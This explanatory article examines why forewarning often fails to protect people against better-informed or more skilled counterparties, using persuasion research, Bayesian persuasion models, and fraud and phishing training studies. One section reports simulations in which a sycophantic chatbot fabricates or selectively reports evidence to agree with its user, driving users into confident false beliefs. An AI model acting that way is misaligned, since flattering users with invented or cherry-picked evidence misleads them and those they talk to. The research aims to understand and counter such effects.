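# Why forewarning fails to protect people dealing with more capable counterparties

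## What does it mean to be forewarned about a more capable counterparty?

Forewarning means telling a person, before or during an interaction, that the other side has an advantage, a motive to mislead or a particular tactic. Banks warn customers about callers who pose as the police, websites mark paid placements with the word "Sponsored", and some lawmakers want warning labels on chatbots. People who give these warnings expect that someone who knows what is coming can guard against it, but often that person loses anyway. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told shoppers that a chatbot would promote certain books, and labelled those books. Of these shoppers, 55.5% still chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% of shoppers who got no warning, a difference small enough to be chance. But in the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy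 intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short notice that AI models can have instructions to persuade cut the effect of a chatbot's political arguments by about half.

### Advantages, exploitation and warnings

A counterparty is the other party in a dealing, such as a seller, a caller, a negotiator, or an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as buying or bargaining for a person or a company. It is more capable when it has better information, more skill or practice, or a greater ability to adapt than the person facing it. This can change from one dealing to the next. A surgeon buying a used car, for example, is usually the less capable party.

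An AI sales agent can have all four of these advantages. Information is the simplest, as when a car seller knows about a gearbox fault and the buyer doesn't. Skill is different, because a buyer can know every fact that a professional negotiator knows about a house and still pay too much for it. Practice comes from repetition. A fraudster may run the same script a thousand times, dropping whatever fails, before reaching a victim who will hear it once. Adaptation happens during the interaction, as when a chatbot changes its wording in response to each reply.

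Warnings do not reduce these advantages equally. Telling a buyer about the gearbox removes the seller's information advantage completely, but a warning cannot give someone a negotiator's skill. It can partly offset the counterparty's greater practice, because a description of a common trick teaches a new victim a little of what earlier victims learned. An adaptive counterparty can also respond to the warning itself. People who had paid scammers with gift cards told DeLiema, Volker and Worley (2023) that they had seen the warning signs in the shops, but that the scammers had coached them to ignore the signs (cited in Scam Prevention Research Committee, *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research*, 2024).

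Exploitation means using such an advantage to leave a person worse off than they would have been by refusing, or by dealing on fair terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from mutually beneficial exploitation, where both sides gain but the terms are unfair. The definition's two baselines cover both kinds. In a case from John Locke that the entry retells, a merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. The captain is better off with the anchor than without it, but the merchant has still exploited him because the terms are unfair. The warning a person needs depends on the kind of exploitation. Advice to refuse is enough to protect someone from a fake investment, but a captain who refuses may lose the ship, so he needs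 to know the going price and, ideally, have another merchant to buy from.

Influence is a wider notion that covers changes in what a person believes, chooses or pays, but not in what they think of the source. A chatbot that argues someone out of a false conspiracy theory has influenced that person and probably helped them.

Warnings also differ in what they disclose. Some identify the other side. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one banner above a chat window read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Some reveal the other side's goal, as when Orchinik and Rand told participants which answer the AI would push. Others describe a tactic. Another banner in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues cautioned users that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. A warning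 can also give the odds, like a notice on a trading site stating the share of customers who lose money. People told only that a chatbot is an AI must work out the motive, the tactic and the odds themselves. Knowing only the odds helps them decide how worried to be, but not what to watch for.

### Why people expect warnings to work

The usual theory comes from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them, and how they use that knowledge when someone tries to persuade them. People interpret a tactic differently once they recognise it. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of an online restaurant listing with no hygiene grade. An unsuspecting reader takes the missing grade for an oversight or a glitch, while a reader who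 knows why a business might leave it out sees concealment and may discount the rest of the listing.

Researchers commonly predict from this that recognising a persuasive motive makes people resist, and Orchinik and Rand designed their warning around that prediction. If a message hides its purpose, a disclosure lets people recognise that purpose, and they should then resist.

In the model, coping with persuasion also includes deciding to go along with it, as *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* points out. A shopper may know that a sponsor wants to sell a book and still want it. So a warning can expose a motive without changing the choice, even when the shopper fully understands the warning. Consistent with this, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, notes that findings vary considerably, although knowledge of persuasion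 tactics mostly makes people cope more actively and think less of marketers.

### Four conditions for protection

A warning protects a person only if they remember it, apply it to their own case, work out which move to distrust, and have a better action available. If 70% of the people who reach each of these four steps get through it, only 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) end up protected.

People forget warnings quickly. In a small study by Bullée and colleagues (2016), summarised by the Scam Prevention Research Committee, people who had received a leaflet about technical-support scams did no better than those who hadn't when researchers staged such a scam two weeks later. A notice at the moment of decision doesn't rely on memory, but people pay less attention to notices they see often, and this can carry over to new notices that look similar.

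People find it hard to apply a warning to themselves. In a survey of 2,000 adults, 83% thought that other people were more likely than they were to fall for a scam. Telling people that they are at risk does not reliably correct this optimism. Weinstein and Klein (1995) tried four kinds of message about health risks, including lists of risk factors in which participants might have recognised themselves, and none reduced it. In a study by Junger and colleagues (2017), a friendly researcher asked people in a shopping area to fill in a questionnaire that requested personal data and bank information. A warning never to share such information was printed at the top of every page, but people who saw it were not significantly less likely to give their bank account number. Forgetting cannot explain this, since the warning was in front of them. Presumably they did not think it applied to the friendly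 researcher.

A forewarned person also has to work out which moves to distrust. A shopper who knows that a chatbot favours some books still has to decide whether its remark that another novel drags in the middle is fair criticism or steering. The Committee recommends warning about specific types of scam or about the general tactics that scammers use, which ought to help here. But in Orchinik and Rand's study of AI persuasion, a general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and a version that also disclosed which side the AI would argue reduced it by 3.5, no detectable improvement. This may be because the AI pushed in one direction throughout, so participants could see where it was heading and resist all of it. A buyer who needs some of what the seller knows cannot resist everything and still make a good purchase.

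Last, the person needs something better to do. A 2003 study of telemarketing fraud by AARP, the American organisation for older people, found that people who made their own plan for getting off a sales call were less responsive to a later sting call. Asking people to imagine the caller as a figure in a black ski mask at the door demanding money did not protect them. This fits wider research on risk messages, in which a stronger sense of danger changes behaviour most when people are confident that they can carry out the recommended action and that it will work. Sometimes no such action exists, as when a tenant with only one possible landlord learns that the landlord bargains well, and then the warning helps little.

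These conditions conflict, because a short, blunt warning is easier to remember than a detailed one but gives the reader less help in telling a dishonest move from an ordinary one.

### Measuring influence

Whether a warning has protected people depends on what they go on to believe, choose or pay. Their opinion of the source is a poor substitute for measuring these outcomes, and it can mislead in either direction. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the banner about sycophancy lowered trust in a flattering chatbot. But after discussing a real quarrel with it, users who had seen the banner were about as sure that they were in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as users who had not. Orchinik and Rand found that attitude change fell by about half after a warning, while trust in generative AI fell by less than one point in 100, a change they could not distinguish from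 zero. Trust scores alone would have suggested that the first warning worked and the second did nothing. The first study measured trust in a particular chatbot and the second measured trust in the technology at large, but neither score would have shown whether the warning reduced the AI's influence.

Advertising research has a longer record of the same gap. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of 61 papers and expressed each effect of disclosure as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Disclosure raised people's understanding that a message was trying to persuade them (0.26) and, less strongly, their resistance to it (0.11). It lowered the credibility of the message or its source (−0.13) and attitudes to the brand (−0.11). The effect on people's intention to buy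 or otherwise favour the brand was −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The persuasion knowledge model therefore does well on recognition and tolerably on resistance, but the meta-analysis found no clear effect on intention, where consumer protection would need one. Stated intention is also a step short of an actual purchase.

A fair test therefore warns a random subset of the people who face the same persuader, then compares what the warned and unwarned people believe, choose or pay.

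### Discernment and general suspicion

A warning that reduces a counterparty's influence may still do more harm than good, because people can avoid scams by turning everything down. Discernment is the ability to tell honest offers or messages from dishonest ones. General suspicion is a greater readiness to reject everything, with no gain in discernment. Persuasion knowledge can turn into general suspicion. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes how people may generalise from one trick they have spotted to the belief that all advertising is untruthful.

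Suppose a person receives 1,000 offers, of which 10 are scams. Before a warning, this person accepts 90% of the honest offers and 40% of the scams. Afterwards, those figures fall to 70% and 20%.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest offers accepted (of 990) | 891 | 693 |
| Scams accepted (of 10) | 4 | 2 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 50 points | 50 points |
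| d-prime | about 1.5 | about 1.4 |

The warning has halved the number of successful scams, from 4 to 2, but the person has also missed out on 198 honest offers, or 99 for every scam avoided. If an honest offer is worth $20 on average, the warning saves money only if a scam costs more than $1,980. Some frauds take far more than that, so general suspicion can be reasonable. The person also loses fewer honest offers per scam avoided when scams are more common. If half of the offers were scams, the same change in acceptance rates would mean losing one honest offer for every scam avoided.

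The person has become no better at telling the two apart. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, measure discernment between true and false news as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. The equivalent here is the gap between acceptance rates, which stays at 50 points. An alternative measure, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. It converts each acceptance rate into a position on the normal curve, written z, and subtracts:

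d-prime = z(honest offers accepted) − z(scams accepted)

D-prime is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 before the warning and 0.52 − (−0.84) = 1.37 afterwards. It falls slightly because the drop in accepted honest offers, from 90% to 70%, is a longer move along the curve than the drop in accepted scams, from 40% to 20%. A warning that cut accepted scams to 20% but left accepted honest offers at 90% would have avoided the same two scams and raised d-prime to 2.1.

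An experiment that showed participants only scams would detect none of this, and its results would show that the warning halved losses. For this reason, Guay and colleagues object to misinformation studies that use only false headlines. Their re-analysis of seven recent studies found cases where belief in false headlines fell significantly, but belief in true ones fell equally and discernment did not change. They also want researchers to state in advance how they weigh avoiding a false belief against losing a true one. In the example above, that means deciding whether avoiding one scam is worth losing 99 honest offers.

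The same doubt applies to Orchinik and Rand's result, as they acknowledge when they call for work on how to make people more discerning. Every participant talked to an AI instructed to persuade, so the experiments cannot show whether the warning would also have made people resist accurate advice. Trust in generative AI held steady, which is somewhat reassuring, but this evidence is indirect because trust and influence turned out to be only loosely connected.

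## Can a perfectly rational person who knows the other side's motives still be misled?

A perfectly rational person would never forget a warning or assume that it applied only to other people. If persuaders mislead people only because people are forgetful and overconfident, better reminders could solve the problem, but reminders will not be enough if persuaders can also mislead someone with neither weakness.

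Theorists usually model rationality with Bayes' rule. When evidence arrives, a person following the rule multiplies their odds on a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who always does this correctly. A persuader can influence even an ideal Bayesian who knows exactly what the persuader wants, but leading such a person into a confident false belief is much harder.

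### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, deciding for example whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

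Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. The prosecutor's best design produces an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people, so an incriminating result leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she convicts. The prosecutor could make her strictly prefer convicting by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people. She convicts 60 defendants while knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

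| Per 100 defendants | No investigation | Prosecutor's design | Fully revealing investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty people convicted | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent people acquitted | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |

The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's investigation, although it changes many of her verdicts. The prosecutor gets the whole gain, going from no convictions to 60 out of 100 cases. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the baseline. By her own standard, the judge is no worse off than if she had ignored the investigation, but she gets 30 fewer verdicts right than if it had been fully revealing. The innocent defendants who go to prison lose far more, and they had no part in the dealings between the judge and the prosecutor.

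Bayes' rule does constrain the prosecutor. The judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all the results she might see, must equal the 30% she started with. Here she is 50% sure of guilt 60% of the time and certain of innocence the other 40%, which averages to 30%. The prosecutor cannot raise this average, but he can choose how her belief varies around it. He brings her belief up to the point of conviction as often as possible, which requires making her certain of innocence in the remaining cases. This does not hurt him, since she would have acquitted in those cases anyway.

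This judge would learn nothing new from a warning about the prosecutor's motives. She would do better if she could commit in advance to a stricter standard of proof, such as convicting only when at least 90% sure. By the same arithmetic, the prosecutor's best investigation would then incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and only about 3 innocent ones, and she would be right about 97% of the time. But the rule would be hard to keep, because when a defendant was 60% likely to be guilty, she would be right more often if she convicted. A prosecutor who expected her to give way would go back to designing weaker investigations.

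The requirement to report honestly also makes the prosecutor persuasive. If he could announce any result he liked, he would always announce guilt, and a judge who knew this would ignore him.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, applied this kind of analysis to long conversations with a flattering chatbot. Their simulated user is unsure about a single fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50:50. In the simulations the vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

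1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in line with her current belief. If she thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that opinion 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately sees two pieces of evidence, which might be two news headlines. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The bot reports one piece. In an impartial round it picks at random and reports accurately. In a sycophantic round it gives whatever report most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, and invents one if necessary.
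4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts.

The sycophancy rate is the chance that the bot flatters the user in a given round. The bot has no view of its own to promote, so if the user ends up deluded, it is only because her opinions and its answers reinforce each other.

A naive user believes that the bot is always impartial, so each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). A single alarming headline moves her from 50% to 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and once alarming reports outnumber reassuring ones by 12, she is more than 99% sure. If she happens to see a few alarming headlines early on, she voices more alarm, and the bot supplies more of them.

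Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. A sycophancy rate of just 10% made it significantly more common, and at 100% half of the users spiralled. At that rate the bot's reports contained no information about vaccines, so users were equally likely to become certain of the truth or of the falsehood, depending on the opinion they first voiced. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with conversations half as long and found that 44.5% of naive users spiralled at a sycophancy rate of 80%. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading chatbots have sycophancy rates of 50% to 70%.

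Invented evidence accounts for only part of this. A bot that made up reports at random misled fewer naive users than one that made them up to please the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) similarly concludes that a Bayesian who is shown examples chosen to fit her theory, and takes them for independent evidence, grows more confident but gets no closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, 557 people tried to work out a hidden number rule. Of those who saw random examples, 29.5% succeeded, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot.

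To model a warning, Chandra and colleagues introduced an informed user, who knows that the bot may flatter her and exactly how it would do so, but not how often. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely. After each report she revises her beliefs about vaccines and about the bot at the same time, more carefully than any real reader of a warning label would.

The warning greatly reduced spiralling. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports that the axis on the chart of spiralling rates for informed users runs only to 1.5%, while the one for naive users runs to 60%. In Konigsberg's shorter conversations, fewer than 0.2% of informed users spiralled. Still, Chandra and colleagues found that informed users spiralled significantly more often with a bot that flattered 10% to 50% of the time than with an impartial one.

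Bayes' rule keeps the informed user's risk low. If she starts at 50:50, evidence that justifies 99% confidence in a claim has to be 99 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. So if she understands her source correctly, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. This limit holds on average across the sycophancy rates she considers possible, so her risk at one particular rate can be somewhat higher. A naive user has no such limit, because she is wrong about where her evidence comes from. Most of the damage in these simulations therefore comes from misunderstanding the source, which a good enough warning can correct.

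Chandra and colleagues put more weight on the remaining risk. They quote the remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. They also note that real users may fall well short of perfect rationality. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who was convinced he had made a mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

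### Why mild flattery and selected truths are hard to detect

The risk of a spiral fell for informed users once the sycophancy rate reached 60%. These users detect flattery from how often the bot agrees with them, and constant agreement is easy to notice. The probabilities in the model are enough to calculate how often each kind of bot would agree with a true opinion and with a false one.

| Type of bot | Agrees with a true opinion | Agrees with a false opinion |
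|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 60% | 40% |
| Flatters in 30% of rounds, inventing evidence if needed | 72% | 58% |
| Flatters in 80% of rounds, inventing evidence if needed | 92% | 88% |
| Flatters in every round, using only true evidence | 84% | 64% |

Suppose a user keeps telling a bot that vaccines are dangerous. If she were right, an impartial bot would agree with her 60% of the time. If the bot agrees 88% of the time, she can soon tell that something is wrong. If it agrees 58% of the time, she can hardly tell whether she is right or the bot is flattering her. She could find out by arguing the opposite for a while. An impartial bot that agreed with her 60% of the time would agree with the opposite view only 40% of the time, whereas a mildly flattering bot would agree with the opposite view even more often than with her original one. But as she becomes surer that vaccines are dangerous, she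 voices the opposite view less often, so she becomes less likely to run this test as her need for it grows.

A bot that reports only true evidence can still mislead an informed user. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that could choose which evidence to report but could not invent any. Among naive users, it caused fewer spirals than a bot that could fabricate evidence, but more than an impartial bot. For informed users, it was more dangerous than the fabricating bot, and its effect was significant at every sycophancy rate from 20% upwards. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is harder to detect statistically than fabrication, and the table supports this. When both headlines contradict the user, a truthful bot has to report one of them, so even if it flatters at every opportunity, it agrees with a false opinion only 64% of the time. That is again close to the 60% agreement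 that an impartial bot would give someone who was right. Fact-checking would not expose the bot either, since every headline it reports is accurate.

A warning about false statements doesn't help a buyer when the salesperson mentions only a car's good points, all of them real. The buyer has no false statement to catch and has to ask what the salesperson left out.

### Knowing the opponent but not the move

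Unlike most people, the informed user has a complete list of the things the bot might do, but someone facing a more skilled opponent has no such list. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, as an example. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player can predict that Deep Blue will win, but not which moves it will make. Yampolskiy (2019) presents a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans.

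The article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. You therefore give each move the same probability for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes an odd move, it is probably a blunder, but the same move from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something you missed.

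A house buyer who is warned that a professional negotiator is more skilled can predict paying too much, but each concession and remark may still seem reasonable. If the buyer could tell which one would prove costly, the negotiator would not be the more skilled party. Bargaining is harder than chess in one respect, because a surprising offer from a strong negotiator may be a trap or may benefit both sides, and the warning does not help the buyer tell which. In chess, whatever helps one player hurts the other, so a strong opponent's surprising move is always bad news.

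None of this makes the weaker party helpless, and the article explicitly rejects that conclusion. In a very simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, superior intelligence is no advantage, because a competent player can always force at least a draw. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a novice who cannot imagine what a chess program will do on the board still knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. So a weaker party can gain by limiting the available moves, for example by accepting only a standard contract at a published price or, most drastically, by refusing to deal at all.

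### Refusing to deal or to be persuaded

Economic theory offers some support for refusal. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. It concerns rational, risk-averse people who have already made every trade that benefits them all, and who agree about how to interpret evidence. If each then receives some private information, they will still not trade with each other, because the only remaining motive is the hope of winning a bet, and the other side's willingness to take that bet is a sign that it is a bad one.

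Their worked example shows how much reasoning this takes. Ann and Bob consider an even bet of one dollar, which Ann wins if a certain event happens and Bob wins if it does not. The world is in one of five conditions, and Ann and Bob each have only a rough idea which.

| Condition | Chance that Ann wins | What Ann knows | What Bob knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
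| 3 | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose that the true condition is 3. Given what they each know, Ann and Bob both put their own chance of winning at two-thirds, so both want to bet. Ann might consider what she can infer from Bob's acceptance. If she assumes that Bob considers only his own information, she will conclude that he would accept in both conditions 3 and 4, so she learns nothing and bets anyway.

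Ann has to reason further. Bob would refuse in condition 1, where he knows that he will probably lose. So when Ann knows that the condition is 1 or 2, an acceptance from Bob would mean that it is 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. She should also refuse in condition 5, and Bob can work this out. So when he knows that the condition is 4 or 5, an acceptance from Ann would mean that it is 4, which is bad for him, and he should refuse too. Both would then accept only in condition 3, where the bet is even, and anyone with the slightest dislike of risk would turn down an even bet.

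A warning that Bob has private information would therefore not protect Ann on its own. She also has to work out when Bob would say no, and how his answer depends on what he expects from her. This matters in any case of adverse selection, where the better-informed side accepts mainly deals that are bad for the other side. For example, a bidder for a company faces adverse selection when the owner, who knows what it is worth, accepts the bid.

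The theorem is much less useful as a guide to everyday dealings, because it assumes that people have no reason to trade except differences in what they know. Most purchases are made for other reasons, as when a commuter needs a car more than the dealer does or a homeowner buys insurance to avoid ruin. Such people can gain from a deal with someone who knows more than they do, and they would lose that gain by refusing.

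A person can also refuse to be persuaded. Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, republished on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019, defends this as a sensible policy for many people. As a young man, Alexander read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right too, and so did the replies to them. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing and whose theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should believe the professors however good a rival theory sounded.

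Under Bayes' rule, a person is right to ignore convincing arguments if false arguments sound exactly as convincing as true ones. In that case, hearing a convincing argument multiplies the odds that its conclusion is true by 1, which leaves them unchanged. But whether this condition holds depends on who is arguing as well as on the listener's judgement. Where most speakers are honest and well informed, most of the convincing arguments a person hears will be true, and someone who ignores them will miss many true conclusions.

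The courtroom example shows how much a judge can lose by ignoring investigators because some are manipulative. Suppose that 90% of investigators run fully revealing investigations, 10% use the prosecutor's design, and the judge cannot tell which is which. If she acts on every result, she is right 97% of the time, because her only mistakes are the innocent people whom the manipulative investigators incriminate. If she ignores every result and acquits everyone, she is right 70% of the time. She gets 27 fewer verdicts right in every 100 and gains nothing in return, since even in the manipulative investigations, acting on the result is right at least as often as acquitting everyone.

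Users in the chatbot simulations also lose information when they discount what the bot says. Over 100 rounds with an impartial bot, typically about 60 reports will support the truth and 40 will not, which is enough to justify odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favor of the truth. A user who ignored every report would stay at 50:50. Chandra and colleagues found that informed users stayed close to 50:50 when the bot was highly sycophantic, because they had learned to discount it and had no other source.

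This also affects people the user talks to. Konigsberg added a listener who talks to the user after the user's conversation with the bot. At a sycophancy rate of 80%, the listener's average belief in the truth was 9.8 percentage points lower than with an impartial bot if the user was naive, and 9.4 points lower if the user was informed. Konigsberg interprets this as informed users passing on nearly as much bias as naive ones. However, the measure does not distinguish listeners who came to believe a falsehood from those who did not learn the truth. Much of the 9.4-point drop probably comes from listeners not learning the truth, because a user stuck near 50:50 has little of it to share.

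Refusing to deal may still be the better choice when a bad counterparty can do serious damage. Suppose honest advice is worth $50 to a client and dishonest advice costs $500. The client does better by refusing all advice only if more than one adviser in 11 is dishonest. If 95% are honest, a client who refuses gives up an average of $22.50 per consultation. A more capable adviser can do more good if honest and more harm if dishonest, so high capability alone is not a reason to refuse.

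Alexander does not recommend refusing every argument. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and ignores clever arguments mainly in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deception. He also thinks society would lose something if everyone learned to distrust arguments, because only people who never learn this can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. His other example is doctors, who ignore exciting new studies until institutions have evaluated them. In both cases, refusal does little harm because a better source is available. A patient can safely dismiss a persuasive website if a good doctor can answer the same question, but a patient with nobody else to ask may go without an answer.

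## Do warnings and training stop people falling for fraud?

Warnings and training prevent some fraud, but in most trials the effect is small or fades within months, even though fraud should be one of the easier cases for a warning. The right response is to refuse, and refusing usually does little harm, because a customer who hangs up on a caller claiming to be from the bank can ring the bank back. The largest effect in real working conditions comes from warnings on the fraudulent message itself.

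The evidence is still limited. In their review *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, Hanoch, Wood and colleagues (2026) describe psychological research on fraud, including its prevention, as "just emerging". Most tests of training took place in laboratories or other controlled settings, and the reviewers found few field experiments on large public campaigns.

### Warnings to past victims

Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested warnings on people who had already fallen for telemarketing scams. Elderly volunteers at an AARP call centre phoned them to talk about fraud and warn them about one of two types of scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant phoned both them and a control group who had received no warning, and pitched a mock scam. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, the caller said that they qualified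 for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply. They only had to accept a package containing information and an invoice, not pay on the spot.

Both warnings made people less likely to accept without reservation. A warning about the grant scam itself led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only at two weeks. A warning about a different scam still had an effect at four weeks, but it led more people to accept sceptically. This was weaker protection, because a sceptical person might still have paid the invoice later. The details that let someone recognise a particular scam may fade sooner than a general sense of caution.

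A more recent trial measured responses to real scams. In *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) worked with the United States Postal Inspection Service to post a series of messages to a random subset of 2,253 past victims. The messages were designed to help them resist and report mail fraud. Over four months, the campaign lowered the share of people who responded to further scams by five percentage points. The p-value of 0.029 means that the data are compatible with a true reduction of about half a point to about nine and a half points. At the central estimate, the campaign stops one recipient in 20 from responding again, so if a response costs a victim $100 on average, the campaign saves $5 per recipient.

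Surveys suggest a much bigger benefit. Hanoch and colleagues cite a study of people who had reported fraud, in which those who already knew about a scam were 80% less likely to respond to it. But the study didn't assign that knowledge at random, and people who keep up with news about scams are probably more careful in other ways.

Past victims may also be unusually willing to listen. Hanoch and colleagues report that researchers in Denmark found no effect on later fraud from a warning message to 11,447 bank clients aged 40 and over. But such a study could easily miss a modest benefit. If 1% of the clients lost money to fraud during the study, that would be only about 114 people.

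### Teaching people to recognise investment fraud

None of these experiments shows whether warned people also turned down honest offers. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, with 1,976 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Some watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, some read the same material, and a control group got neither. The lesson covered five tactics: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and giving small gifts so that people feel obliged.

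Everyone then considered three investments. The researchers had adapted two from real scams and copied the third from a large brokerage firm. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest if they had the money.

| Average willingness to invest | No lesson | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Legitimate offer | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 |
| Legitimate minus fraudulent | −0.27 | 1.48 | 1.59 |

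Without the lesson, people slightly preferred the frauds. The lesson reversed this preference. It also somewhat reduced support for the honest offer, but it improved discernment by nearly two points on the scale. Participants' expectations changed in the same way. The control group on average put the chance of losing money at 29% for the fraudulent investments and 32% for the legitimate one. After either lesson, those figures were about 55% and 36%.

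Six months later, people who had seen only one lesson were no better at spotting frauds than people who had seen none. Half of those who took a lesson had been shown the other version after three months as a reminder. They were still less willing to invest in the frauds, including some that were new to them, and no less willing to invest in the legitimate offers. The Scam Prevention Research Committee reports similar fading elsewhere. The benefits of one security course disappeared within a month, and six months after a phishing tutorial, people were no better at spotting phishing emails than they had been before it.

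The lesson also did less for participants with lower financial literacy or cognitive ability, who were among those who most needed it. Six months later, those of them who had only read the text were less worried about losing money on the frauds than similar people who had read nothing. Even the good results came from a favourable test, in which participants risked imaginary money, nobody hurried them over the phone, and the fraudulent offers used several of the tactics they had just learned about.

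Other lessons have made people more suspicious in general. In a Kenyan study that Hanoch and colleagues describe, people who received tips on spotting fraudulent text messages flagged more of the frauds but also more of the genuine messages. A short text message may not contain enough clues to tell the two apart, whereas a page-long investment pitch usually does. Practice with feedback may help people remember what they learn. In an experiment by DeLiema and colleagues (2025), also in the review, participants labelled emails and websites as real or fraudulent and found out immediately whether they were right. They were still more accurate two to three weeks later, while people who had only read the tips were not.

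### Phishing training at work

Employers have tested training on a far larger scale. Phishing emails trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment, or typing a password into a fake website. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a training page to anyone who clicks, on the theory that people learn best right after a mistake.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider, in 2023. The tests used ten emails, and each employee received one a month. The provider divided staff at random into five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise, and its content was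 either general or specific to the email that had fooled them.

Across the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, whose average was about 14%. So training prevented roughly one click in eight. That reduction is useful to an individual but does little for an organisation, because an attacker may need only one person to click. If an attacker sends one of these emails to ten untrained employees, and they decide independently, there is about a 77% chance that at least one will click. With ten trained employees, the chance is still about 72%.

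Choosing a better email raises an attacker's click rate by far more than training lowers it. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about the holiday policy, a 29-point difference that is about 17 times the effect of the training. The tests also couldn't distinguish careful staff from careless ones. About 10% clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided seven emails in a row.

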